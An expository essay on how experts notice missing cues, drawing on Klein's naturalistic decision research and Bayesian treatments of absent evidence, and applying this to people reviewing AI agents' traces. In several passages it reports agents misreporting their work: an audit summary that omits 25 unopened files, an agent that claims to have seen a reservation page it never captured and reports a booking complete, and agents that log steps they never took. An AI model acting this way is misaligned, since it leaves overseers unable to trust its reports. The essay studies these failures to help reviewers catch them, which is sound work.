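# Noticing What Is Missing: Absent Cues and Violated Expectations in Expert Judgment, and in the Review of Agents' Work

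## What an absent cue is and when it counts as evidence

An absent cue is a sign that an observer had reason to expect but that did not appear. Experienced firefighters, nurses and military commanders sometimes detect trouble by noticing one, and psychologists who study expert judgment have tried to explain how. Some of them use the term "negative cue". The same question now comes up in office work, where people give long jobs to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps on a person's behalf. Whoever checks a job has to find both what the agent did badly and what it did not do.

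In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent change the structure of its customer database. The agent reports success and hands over a record of its steps: it opened the database, altered two tables, ran the tests, and closed the connection. All the tests passed. Every recorded step is in order, but the engineer reviewing the job notices that there is no backup step, and the company's practice is to copy the data before altering it. The agent may have skipped the backup, or it may have made one without recording it.

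A *cue* is any feature of a situation from which an observer can learn something about its state, such as a smell of smoke or a line in a log. An *expectancy* is a belief, often unspoken, about what one will see or what will happen next if the situation is what it seems to be. The engineer's expectancy was that a job of this sort, properly done, would show a backup line somewhere above the first alteration. An *expectancy violation* is a mismatch between what someone expected and what they observed. In many violations, something unexpected appears, such as an error message in a run that looked healthy. Others involve an *absent cue*, which is a cue that should have appeared if the situation were as believed, but did not.

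Whether a record has an absent cue therefore depends on what the reader expects to find in it. The engineer's record also doesn't mention lunch, but this isn't an absent cue because no one expects it to. A trainee who had never heard of backups could read the whole record and find no absent cue.

### What can be missing

Three kinds of absence matter here: an event that did not happen, a step the agent did not take, and information nobody gave.

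The best-known example of an event that did not happen is in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", where a dog fails to bark and Sherlock Holmes concludes that the dog knew the culprit. In the database case, the missing event might be the storage system's usual notice of a new file.

A *skipped step* is an action the task required and the agent did not take. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the records of customer-support agents, gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer without first confirming that the customer is eligible. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which includes a scoring scheme for coding agents, mentions an agent that starts editing code when the established workflow calls for a specification and then a plan. These omissions may not show in the finished product. If the customer was eligible, for instance, the refund is still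 correct. A *silent defect* is a fault in finished work that no failed check or error message reveals, such as a missing backup, which does no harm until somebody needs it.

An absent cue can be information that nobody gave. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which the agent opened 75 of 100 files. The agent's report discussed at some length what the review had covered but never mentioned the 25 unopened files. Since the agent did not claim to have read every file, a reader could have caught the gap only by expecting a coverage figure and noticing that there wasn't one.

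Information can go missing while the thing it concerns carries on. In *The silence that speaks*, Yates describes how Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed during the Second World War that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research was continuing and that the Allies were hiding it because they wanted a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to act. The engineer has the same puzzle on a smaller scale. A line is missing from a log, and she wants to know whether the step was skipped or just wasn't logged.

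How far she can get depends on what the agent hands over, which is usually the result, a summary the agent wrote, and a *trace*, the record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list what current systems put in a trace: the planned steps, text descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots where the agent used a browser. Not everyone reads the trace. Of twelve employees of a large technology firm who tried a web-browsing agent, four looked mainly at the final result, and another four checked further only if something in the output seemed wrong.

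A trace is also one-sided because it lists only what the agent did. In one of the tasks, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Participants in a follow-up study by the same group asked for more help seeing when and why the agent had failed to find what it was looking for.

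Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether a step is absent. When the grading model in *trajectory-judge* receives only the agent's goal and final answer, its prompt adds that being unable to see the steps is not evidence of failure. The rule is sound because the steps would be hidden from the model whether or not the agent had failed.

### When silence is evidence

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that under ordinary conditions absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar motto. A Bayesian approach treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability. Suppose a man is unsure whether a bear has visited his cabin, and tracks in the snow are more likely if one has. If he looks for tracks and finds none, then by those rules the probability that a bear visited must fall. The inference fails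 if he never looked, because he would have seen no tracks either way. It also fails if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is then just as likely with a bear as without one.

Stephens's proof gives the direction of the change and leaves its size open. The size comes from a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. For an absent cue the observation is that nothing appeared, so the ratio is

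(1 − P(cue if trouble)) / (1 − P(cue if all is well))

where P stands for a probability between 0 and 1. The top of the fraction is the chance of silence when something has gone wrong. The bottom is the chance of silence when nothing has. Multiply the odds of trouble before the observation by this ratio, and the product is the odds of trouble after it.

Suppose the agent skips the backup in one job in ten. When it makes a backup, it leaves a log line 95% of the time. When it skips the backup, a line still appears 2% of the time, perhaps because the agent logged the step before abandoning it. The ratio for a missing line is then (1 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.95), or 0.98 / 0.05, which is 19.6. The odds of a skip start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 19.6 gives about 2.2 to 1, a probability of about 69%.

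Counting jobs gives the same answer and is easier to check. Of 1,000 jobs, 100 skip the backup, and 98 of those leave no line in the record. The other 900 make the backup, but 45 of them also leave no line. So 143 records lack the line, and 98 of those come from jobs that skipped the backup.

If the agent logged only 30% of the backups it makes, with the other figures unchanged, 630 of the 900 good jobs would leave no line. Adding the 98 skips that also leave no line gives 728 records without one, of which about 13% are skips. The engineer started at 10%, so the missing line would be almost no evidence of a skip, even though the record she sees is identical.

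| Share of completed backups that leave a log line | Likelihood ratio of a missing line | Chance of a skip, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | 92% |
| 95% | 19.6 | 69% |
| 80% | 4.9 | 35% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 2% | 1 | 10% |

In the bottom row, a line is equally rare whether the backup ran or was skipped, so its absence is not evidence either way. A judge who cannot see the agent's steps is in the same position, because no steps are visible whether or not the agent took them.

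The values in the table vary only because the bottom of the fraction changes. The top is already 0.98 and can't exceed 1. The observer therefore has to know how reliably the cue appears *when all is well*, which they can learn from routine jobs but not from a file of past disasters. The starting odds matter too. If only one job in a hundred skips the backup, silence from the 95% logger raises the chance of a skip from 1% to about 17%, which justifies a phone call but perhaps nothing more.

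The 2% figure assumes that the agent rarely logs steps it did not take, but some agents do log such steps. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel-booking run in which the agent said it could see the reservation page without having taken the snapshot that would have shown it. It then added two flights to the user's real calendar and reported the booking complete. Suppose the database agent behaved similarly and wrote a backup line for half of the backups it skipped. A missing line would still be useful evidence, though the chance that it meant a skipped backup would fall from 69% to 53%. A line that is present would lose much more of its value, because the chance that the backup had been skipped anyway would rise from about 0.2% to 5.5%. The paper recommends judging a run by the state that the tools observed and by what the run left behind.

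Mazor's *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with a famously strong odour, and suspects that the shop has none. The shopper then doubts their own nose, so they sniff a mandarin. They smell it clearly and are now confident that there are no durians. The mandarin showed that the shopper's nose was working, though it gave no information about the shop's stock. The engineer can test the agent's logging in the same way, by finding an old job whose backup file she can see in storage and checking whether that job's record has the line.

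She can also look for a different cue. Suppose a completed backup leaves a file in storage 99% of the time and a skipped one never does. If she checks and finds no file, the ratio for that absence is 100. Even with the poor logger, her 13% then rises to about 94%, provided the faults that lose log lines are not the same faults that lose files.

Some sources are meant to be complete. If a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train does not stop at Hatfield. Philosophers call this property *epistemic closure*, meaning that the source contains everything there is to know on the matter. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, point out that closure comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of an office picnic remarks that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. This is no evidence that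 Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it shows that he is if everyone has replied, and in between, confidence should grow with the number of replies.

Agents' logs are seldom guaranteed to be complete. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on marking agents' behaviour so that others can verify where it came from, lists incomplete logging, execution failures and deletion by the platform as reasons why a verifier may never see a step. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) makes it a rule of diagnosis that "a missing record is not a record of absence", and requires the investigator to state the scope within which a log is complete, for instance that it lists every report a given decision considered. *GroundEval* (2026) applies a similar requirement to agents. Its test asks, for example, whether anyone wrote a postmortem after a certain incident, and a correct "no" is not enough unless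 the agent looked where a postmortem would be.

These rules are stricter than the likelihood ratio. Under them, either the record is complete enough to settle the matter or the answer is unknown, a division that *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) also uses to test language models. The likelihood ratio lets gaps in a partial log count as weak evidence, but it requires a figure for how complete the log is. When nobody has that figure, the strict rules seem safer.

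A missing line is arguably a fault even if the agent did the step. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) makes this case for agents that run telecommunications services. Conventional operators treat a missing log line as a gap in what they can observe. When an agent is in charge, the paper argues, the gap can mean that the system lacks the records needed to justify its actions or recover from them. The database engineer might accept that a skip is only 13% likely and still send the job back because nobody can show her a backup. That is a reasonable policy for deciding whether the work is accountable, but it doesn't establish whether the agent skipped the step.

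### How people reason from absence

Logicians long classed this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, which John Locke named the argument from ignorance. The textbook example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that such arguments can be legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak ones. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same structure as the ghost argument, but it is a decent argument if competent people ran good tests. The ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test likely to detect a ghost, and because few people thought ghosts probable to begin with.

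People's judgments broadly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students short arguments about a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, a train timetable and a set of hospital notes. The question about the notes was whether staff had carried out part of a routine procedure, given that the notes did or did not mention it. The students always found silence less convincing than an explicit supporting statement, but the size of the difference varied with the source. Oddly, they were more convinced that a book was on the shelf when the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.2 on a scale of 0 to 10) than that it was gone when the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). A plausible explanation is that people expect a catalogue to flag exceptions. Some software logs work this way too, recording only failures, so a missing entry suggests that nothing failed.

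Much earlier, Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, described how this reasoning works when the database is one's own memory. They asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because it was not something one would forget. The inference is "I would know if it were true", and they expected it to be stronger for memorable facts and for knowledgeable people.

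To test this, they had 14 students rate how likely certain events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece has seen an oriole and a starling, and the question is whether she has ever seen a robin. The average rating across scenarios was 1.26, but it fell to −0.78 when the students also learned that the person did not remember the event. With that information, the average was near neutral (−0.10) if the person was a novice in the subject and −1.46 if the person was an expert. Ratings fell further for memorable events (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for forgettable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59). The sample was small, and the students were judging imaginary people's memories, not their own. Still, the pattern fits the likelihood ratio, because an expert who had experienced the event would be unlikely to forget it.

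*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) applies the idea to information that a source leaves out. A source can affirm a claim, deny it, or say nothing about it. Silence counts as evidence against the claim when the source would be more likely to stay silent if the claim were false than if it were true. In the experiment, 95 students read an application to study mathematics, rated the applicant, read a reference and rated him again. In some versions, the reference said only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. This lowered the ratings when it came from the mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout his final school courses, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability, the same compliment raised the ratings. The difference between teacher and tutor was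 modest and reached significance only on a one-tailed test, so the contrast between the teacher's references is better supported. Similarly, a missing coverage figure in an agent's summary should worry the reader more if that agent usually gives one.

A reference letter arrives once, but many absences build up over time. The observer then has to decide whether an event hasn't happened yet or never happens. In two experiments on such cases, reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) varied how expected an absence was. People's judgments fitted a simple Bayesian model, in which the less probable an absence is, the more it stands out.

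Mazor argues that to judge that something is absent, people must know something about themselves, namely that they would have noticed it had it been present. He describes a supporting experiment by Strack, Förster and Werth, who led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones and others to believe the reverse. The groups differed only in this belief. On a later memory test, those who thought common words were easier to remember were more likely to say that a common word was new to them. They reasoned, in effect, that they would have remembered it.

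Such beliefs vary from person to person. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press asked about 250 people in each of three experiments to decide whether a letter was present in a flickering, noisy image partly covered by black patches. Correct "absent" decisions took longer than correct "present" ones in all three experiments (1.79 seconds against 1.33 in the first). An ideal observer would allow for the patches, because failing to see a letter means less when more of the image is covered. Covering more of the image affected "absent" decisions in opposite directions for different people, though the effect was consistent for each person. Mazor and colleagues conclude that people differ in how far they take account of what they could have seen. The experiments did not test people reading traces, but if the finding holds there, two reviewers could discount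 the same gap in the same log quite differently.

### Noticing and judging

Almost everyone in these studies had help that the engineer did not have. The experimenters told them which absence to consider, so they only had to weigh it. Gentner and Collins told their students what the niece failed to remember. Hahn and colleagues stated that the hospital notes did not mention the procedure. Mazor's observers knew which letter to look for.

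Noticing that something is missing and judging what it means are separate tasks, and the likelihood ratio helps only with the judging. The engineer could calculate her 69% because she had noticed the gap. A colleague who read the same record and missed the gap would not have known there was anything to calculate, however well he knew the agent's logging habits. The reference-letter experiment partly tested noticing, since nobody told the readers that the letter left out the applicant's mathematics, and some remarked on it unprompted. But they were assessing him for a mathematics course from his mathematics teacher's letter, which was a strong hint to look for it.

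An absence is harder to notice when there are fewer hints that something is missing. Hsu, in *When something is missing*, asks how easily one would notice that an acquaintance only ever drinks light beer, since each order is normal on its own. By contrast, in Mazor's example of an alphabet that runs from I straight to K, the missing J is conspicuous because the reader expects a specific letter in a specific place. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) argues that software for explaining data rarely helps users form the expectations they would need to notice what is missing.

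Philosophers disagree over how separate the two tasks are. Anna Farennikova, whose view Mazor discusses, holds that people can perceive an absence directly. For example, someone returning to a café table sees at once, without reasoning, that their laptop is missing. Mazor replies that if a waiter were standing in front of the table, the view would also fail to match what the owner expected, but the owner would not conclude that the laptop was gone. This example shows, fairly convincingly, that a mismatch does not settle what is absent. It does not explain why the owner noticed the mismatch, and researchers hold three different views on that question. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real work under time pressure and uncertainty, hold that experts notice what is missing because they know what should happen. Those who study *omission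 neglect*, the failure to notice or give weight to missing information, hold that missing things are hard to notice. Work on *fixation*, in which a person keeps a mistaken picture of events by explaining away the evidence against it, suggests that expectations can hide what is missing.

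## The view that experts notice what is missing because they know what should happen

In the mid-1980s the US Army, which was developing decision aids for its staff officers, paid a small Ohio firm run by the psychologist Gary Klein to find out how fire commanders choose between options. Commanders at a burning house can do little of what textbooks on decision making used to recommend most, which was to list the options, score each against the same criteria, and choose the one with the highest score. The answer Klein and his colleagues reached also implied an explanation of how a person can notice that something has failed to happen, though they weren't looking for absent cues. Naturalistic researchers have built on it since.

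### What the fire commanders did

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents that had been risky or unusual: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

The researchers divided the incidents into 156 *decision points*, moments when the commander could have acted differently. Often the commanders could not think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done. The researchers had guessed that commanders short of time would narrow the field to two options and compare those, a hypothesis they considered radical. But at 127 of the 156 points, the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the action that goes with it, without considering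 any other. At 11 points the commander had to invent a course of action. Commanders compared options at only 18 points (the report's discussion gives 16), and eight of those came from one fire.

That fire, at an oil pumping station, took a week to contain, and the local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and took the third day off to plan. Eventually they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what was needed. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. The chiefs knew plenty about fires in general, so their trouble suggests that quick recognition comes from experience with a particular kind of fire.

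Leading questions probably don't explain the result. The interviewers first tried to get the officers to describe rules, calculations and comparisons, and asked about other ways of deciding only when that failed. The numbers still depend on how the researchers interpreted what the officers remembered, and nobody formally checked whether two coders would have agreed.

### How the interviews work

These interviews were an early form of the *critical decision method*, which Klein's firm later used with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others. Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe the procedure in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*.

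The interviewer starts by asking for an incident in which experience made a difference. Routine jobs are a poor choice because experts do most of the work without thinking and can say little about it, and so are completely new situations, in which the expert is a novice too. The expert tells the story from beginning to end with few interruptions. The two then go back over it to build a timeline, often with a sketch map, of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. On the next pass, the interviewer stops wherever the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible, and asks what the expert saw, heard or smelled, what they were trying to achieve, and what information they wished they had. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced person would have done.

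The hypothetical questions are most useful for uncovering expectancies. An expert may never have put an expectancy into words, so asking about it directly may not reveal it. When interviewers asked wildland firefighters what might have happened if they had not taken a certain action, the firefighters' answers showed what they had been expecting. Because the method depends on memory, its users generally treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate records.

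### What comes with recognition

In the *recognition-primed decision model*, which Klein and colleagues drew from the fireground interviews, a commander first recognizes a situation as one of a familiar kind, or prototype. A prototype blends many past incidents. Commanders drew on a specific earlier incident at only three decision points. At one of these, a billboard above a burning apartment building reminded the commander of another billboard that had fallen into the street, so he ordered the crowd back.

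According to Klein and MacGregor, experts who recognize a situation know which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect, and which action is typical. At an ordinary house fire, the commander's goal is to put the fire out. The typical action is to send a hose in through the front, because water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. The commander watches the smoke and expects it to turn white when the water reaches the fire and becomes steam.

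What happens next depends on how much time there is and how well the typical action fits. In the simplest form of the model, the commander just does it. In the second form, the commander first imagines carrying it out, and goes ahead if nothing goes wrong in the imagined version. In the third, something does go wrong, and the commander adjusts the action or moves on to the next most typical one. The fireground report has a vivid case of this, in which a woman lay semi-conscious and face down across the metal bars that held up a sign over a highway. The officer in charge of the rescue thought of one standard harness and then another, and rejected both because they fasten from the front. He settled on a ladder belt, the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. (The belt turned out to be too big.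 She slid through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below.)

Expectancies belong to the first step of the model. The commander doesn't work them out separately, because he uses the same knowledge to decide where to aim the hose and to predict what should follow if he has aimed it well. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander had his crew aim their hoses at what looked like the source of the smoke. If they were hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. After about 30 seconds it had not, and he began to worry that he didn't know where the seat was. The fire was burning further inside the building.

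The missing white smoke is a very pure example of an absent cue. The commander expected the smoke to change within a certain time, so he soon suspected that the change was not merely late. A novice who knew only that water makes steam might have kept spraying the wrong spot for several minutes.

A captain at a burning apartment building used the same cue. He had sent crews inside, and when several minutes passed without any white smoke, he correctly concluded that they had not reached the fire. Steel safety doors had blocked their way to the third floor, and they had gone to fetch tools without radioing to say so. The captain could infer from the missing smoke that something had held the crews up, but he learned about the doors only when the crews called in.

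Klein and MacGregor include expectancies in their diagram of the model but draw no step for what happens when one fails. Klein and colleagues write that when the scene doesn't match the prototype, the commander sees the situation afresh, and then reassesses it or changes the plan. They counted only three such decision points. This probably undercounts failed expectancies, because the coders recorded a change in a commander's understanding only when it changed his goals. Even so, there is far more evidence that experts rarely compare options than there is for this account of failed expectancies.

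### Three cases

Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) made one case of a failed expectancy famous. A lieutenant takes his crew into a house to fight what seems to be a kitchen fire. The fire does not respond to water as it should, and the living room is too hot and too quiet. He orders everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor where they had been standing collapses, because the main fire was in the basement.

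Klein and colleagues described what is probably the same incident ten years earlier, though their officer is a captain and they mention no kitchen. He and his men found flames towards the back of a house and turned a hose on them, but the flames kept coming back. The captain usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel the heat and hear how quiet it was. He had no idea what was going on, but he told his men to leave. He was recalling the fire ten years after it happened, and the report gives two versions, which disagree about whether he was already outside when the floor fell.

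The captain credited a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation is that in the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together. He noticed that in this fire they did not. Two of the signs were absences: the room did not cool when the water hit the flames, and he heard very little, though a fire that hot should have been loud. The third sign was the presence of more heat than the flames in front of him could account for. The quiet was odd only because of the heat, since a house with a small fire in a back room may well be quiet.

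He also detected a problem and left before he could identify it. A reviewer who feels uneasy about a piece of work but cannot yet say why is in a similar position.

The second case, from the journal article *Problem Detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2005), is a cleaner example of an absent cue. The article draws on more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interview studies. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US Navy cruiser received a false report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. Every ship nearby should have detected a real one and warned the others. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, kept his defences up, and turned most of his attention to other matters.

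He noticed the absence of messages from other ships, though nothing on his own ship looked or sounded unusual. He could notice it only because he knew what those ships' sensors could detect and how their crews would behave. Such evidence can be strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the first report left him 90% sure of a missile, and that each of three nearby ships would report a real one 80% of the time. If the ships detect and report independently, the chance that all three stay silent about a real missile is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If there is no missile, silence is nearly certain, so hearing nothing from the three ships would lower his confidence from 90% to about 7%.

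Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a radio fault has silenced all three at once. His confidence in the missile would then fall only to about 49%, and he would be foolish to relax. The commander's judgment therefore depended on knowing that the radio network was working, as well as on his knowledge of missiles. It was sensible to keep up his defences while he attended to other things.

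In the third case, an experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a trainee near the end of a shift. As she walked past an incubator, a baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She saw from his chart that his temperature was unstable. A puncture in his heel, made several minutes earlier for a blood test, was still bleeding. The trainee said he seemed rather sleepy. The nurse at once fetched a doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

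The trainee had noticed the baby's temperature dropping over four readings and had turned up the incubator's heat each time, because she thought he was cold. The experienced nurse saw the same readings as part of a pattern and took them to mean that he was ill.

The nurse's case is often told alongside the other two, but it is an expectancy violation, not an absent cue. The mottled skin, the rounded belly, the bleeding heel and the temperature readings were all visible. The cruiser commander had nothing to look at or listen to, whereas the nurse could see blood, even if the bleeding could also be described as the absence of a clot. Her case is good evidence that knowledge determines how people interpret visible signs, but weaker evidence that it makes them notice what isn't there.

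### Fitting data to a frame

The recognition-primed decision model describes commanders whose first impression is right more fully than it describes how they recover when it is wrong. Klein and his colleagues later developed the data-frame theory to explain that recovery. A *frame* is the story, script, map or other structure a person currently uses to explain the data. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short page on his website, defines sensemaking as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". The page dates the theory to 2006, but Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, had already set out its main parts.

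A few pieces of data bring a frame to mind, and the frame then determines what else the person looks for and what counts as data. Phillips and Battaglia give the example of a restaurant script, in which a host shows you to a table, a server takes the drinks order, and then the appetisers and the meal arrive. A customer who knows this script expects each event, and so notices if nobody comes to take the order. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes this kind of expectation as a "slot" in the frame that data can fill, and an empty slot is probably the closest the theory comes to a mechanism for noticing absences. In the database job, the engineer's frame had a slot for a backup before the first alteration, and nothing in the record filled it.

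The pieces of data that first bring a frame to mind are its *anchors*. There are usually one or two, and at most three or four. For the nurse, the anchors seem to have been the baby's colour and mottled skin. Anchors make the process fast but also risky, because everything that follows depends on a couple of early impressions.

Sieck and colleagues propose that experts have many *fragmentary mental models*, such as local connections between cause and effect, rules of thumb and familiar patterns, and assemble them into a frame when a situation calls for it. They think it unrealistic that experts carry a complete working model of anything as complicated as a fire or a newborn baby. Examples of fragments are "white smoke means that water has reached the fire" and "nearby ships report missiles".

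This makes the theory more believable as an explanation of absent cues. The fire captain needed only a fragment linking heat to noise, not a full theory of how buildings burn, to find the quiet suspicious. It also suggests that experts are likely to catch a missing item that one of their fragments covers, but may well overlook an equally important item that none of them covers.

Phillips and Battaglia illustrate the process with a student pilot named Joe, who was flying a small Cessna alone across Ohio to an airport about 45 minutes to the south. His frame was his planned route. Joe went through five of the theory's six activities.

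He began by *elaborating* the frame, or adding new data to it, as he matched the towns and airfields below with his map. The first town looked a little too large, but he supposed that it had grown since the map was made. A runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from its direction on the map, and he let that pass too. He was *preserving* the frame by explaining away data that did not fit. After half an hour he flew over a runway that was more than 45 degrees off, and he began *questioning* the frame. His instruments showed him on course, but the land below was covered in trees. He believed that flat land in Ohio is always cleared for farming, so he reasoned that he was probably over the hills east of his route. When he reached the Ohio River, the bends and smokestacks did not match the map, and he knew that he was lost. He was now *seeking* a frame, searching for data from which to build a new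 one. From the shape of the river, he worked out that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east. He replaced his old account of where he was with this new one, which is *reframing*, and planned another route. One of his instruments had been off by about 20 degrees.

Joe skipped the activity of *comparing* frames. Neonatal nurses often gather evidence that a baby is doing well and, at the same time, that the baby is developing an infection, until one account is clearly better. Joe had only one account for most of his flight, so each oddity was evidence only for the vague possibility that he was wrong. The activities don't have to come in a fixed order, and many episodes never get beyond elaborating.

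An absent cue has its effect at the questioning stage, where Sieck and colleagues list violated expectancies along with inconsistent data and anomalies. What happens next is less certain. Joe's expectancies failed several times before he doubted his route, and each time he found an innocent explanation. Someone who does this for too long is fixated, but preserving a frame by explaining away data is sometimes correct. In *Problem Detection*, a nurse suspects that a large newborn has low blood sugar because the baby is pale, sweaty and shaking. A quick test shows an acceptable level. She repeats it several times, rightly decides that the test strips or her own technique must be at fault, and eventually gets a laboratory test, which shows a level of 25, when anything below 45 is critical.

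Phillips and Battaglia conclude, partly from experiments with Army officers and Marine lieutenants, that experts have better frames, not a superior way of reasoning. Experts know more about causes and effects in their field and draw finer distinctions. If so, noticing absences is not a general talent that a person can carry from one job to another, and the cruiser commander would presumably have noticed nothing wrong with the baby.

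Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, accept most of the data-frame theory but find the word "frame" too loose, because it covers both general beliefs about how things work and beliefs about the case at hand. They describe a training exercise in which military analysts had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages. The analysts had a printed table of the frequencies each type of radio uses, which is general knowledge about radios. They also drew a map of which units were where, which was their account of this particular enemy. The theory calls both the table and the map frames.

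The distinction is useful for absent cues because it shows which belief the observer has to give up. The commander at the plastics factory believed in general that smoke turns white soon after water hits the seat of a fire, and he believed that he was hitting the seat of this one. When the smoke stayed dark, he kept the first belief and gave up the second. Someone less sure of the general rule might have decided instead that plastic fires take longer. A missing cue counts against an observer's view of the present case only if the observer trusts the general rule that led them to expect it.

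Attfield and colleagues also point out that people often use several frames at once, which fits the Exocet case well. The commander needed one frame for a missile attack and another for how ships share warnings, and he noticed the absence of warnings only when he put the two together. If he had thought only about the attack, he would have watched his own radar and had no reason to think about other people's messages.

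### How people come to doubt a frame

*Problem Detection* focuses on the moment when someone first suspects that things are going wrong. Most research on problem solving skips this moment, because experimenters usually hand people the problem. Klein, Pliske and colleagues reviewed incidents from earlier studies of nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and fire commanders, among others. They added five interviews with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons. They were looking for hypotheses and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

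They argue mainly against a model that the management scholar David Cowan published in 1986. In it, people compare the situation they observe with the one they want. Small discrepancies build up unnoticed until they pass a threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether the situation is a problem. This is a natural way to think about a machine that is slowly wearing out or a project that is slipping behind schedule.

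Klein, Pliske and colleagues accept much of what Cowan says about the factors that affect detection, but they object to the core of the model on three grounds. First, they think the discrepancy that matters is between what a person observes and what they *expected*, more than what they wanted. Second, they argue that Cowan takes discrepancies for granted, when the hard part is recognizing them. The trainee nurse had four falling temperature readings in front of her and didn't see that they meant anything. Third, they doubt that suspicion grows steadily. Someone who hasn't been alarmed by several small discrepancies has probably been explaining them away, and may be more committed to the mistaken frame than before. On this view, the evidence has little effect for a long time, and then the person abandons the frame all at once.

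The first objection is especially persuasive for absent cues. The cruiser commander would have wanted silence from the other ships, so the silence did not conflict with his wishes. It was informative only because he had been told to expect an attack, and an attack would have produced messages. Similarly, everything visible in a database job with a clean record and no failed tests is what the engineer wants to see.

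The article acknowledges that the third objection is more speculative, and proposes testing whether a conclusive piece of contrary evidence has less effect on people who have already explained away a series of minor anomalies. The incidents also offer some support for Cowan. In one, a nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and suspected seizures, but the doctors disagreed. Over the next two nights the tremors grew stronger and more frequent, the baby's oxygen level fell with each one, and he began to thrust his tongue. A physician ordered tests only after these changes, and the tests found severe bleeding in the brain. The nurse suspected seizures from the start, much as Klein, Pliske and colleagues would predict, while the doctors seem more like Cowan's observers, who needed the signs to accumulate.

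The article leaves room for both patterns, because it describes three ways people come to question a frame. Sometimes a plain fact contradicts it. In a naval exercise, a commander who expected a raid of about 40 aircraft saw six approaching and took them for the first wave. Then more than 30 appeared from another direction, and it was obvious that the six had been a decoy. In other cases, discrepancies accumulate, as Cowan said, though the authors expect the change of mind to be sudden. And sometimes a person sees what a subtle cue implies before any plain contradiction appears. The authors put the absence of an event in this last group, along with very slow changes and signs that a noisy background obscures.

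Experts' knowledge helps them predict what should happen, but it can also give them a reason not to worry yet when something is missing. In the naval exercise, the commander expected 40 aircraft and did not act when 34 of them were missing at first. He knew that large raids often fly in groups of six to eight, so a group of six looked normal and he expected the rest to follow. He had no reason to doubt this until they arrived from the wrong direction.

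According to the article, whether someone picks up a subtle cue depends on expertise, stance and the management of attention. Expertise includes the ability to see fine differences, a sense of what is typical, and an understanding of how instruments can mislead. It also includes expectations, which the authors consider critical for noticing that something that should have happened did not.

*Stance* is a person's attitude to the situation, which can range from denial that anything could go wrong to near-hysteria over trivial signs. In about half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already vigilant, which helped them see what early cues meant. Skilled weather forecasters arrive at work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching, while less skilled ones often just try to produce the best estimate. Two people with the same knowledge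 could therefore notice different things if only one of them is looking for trouble.

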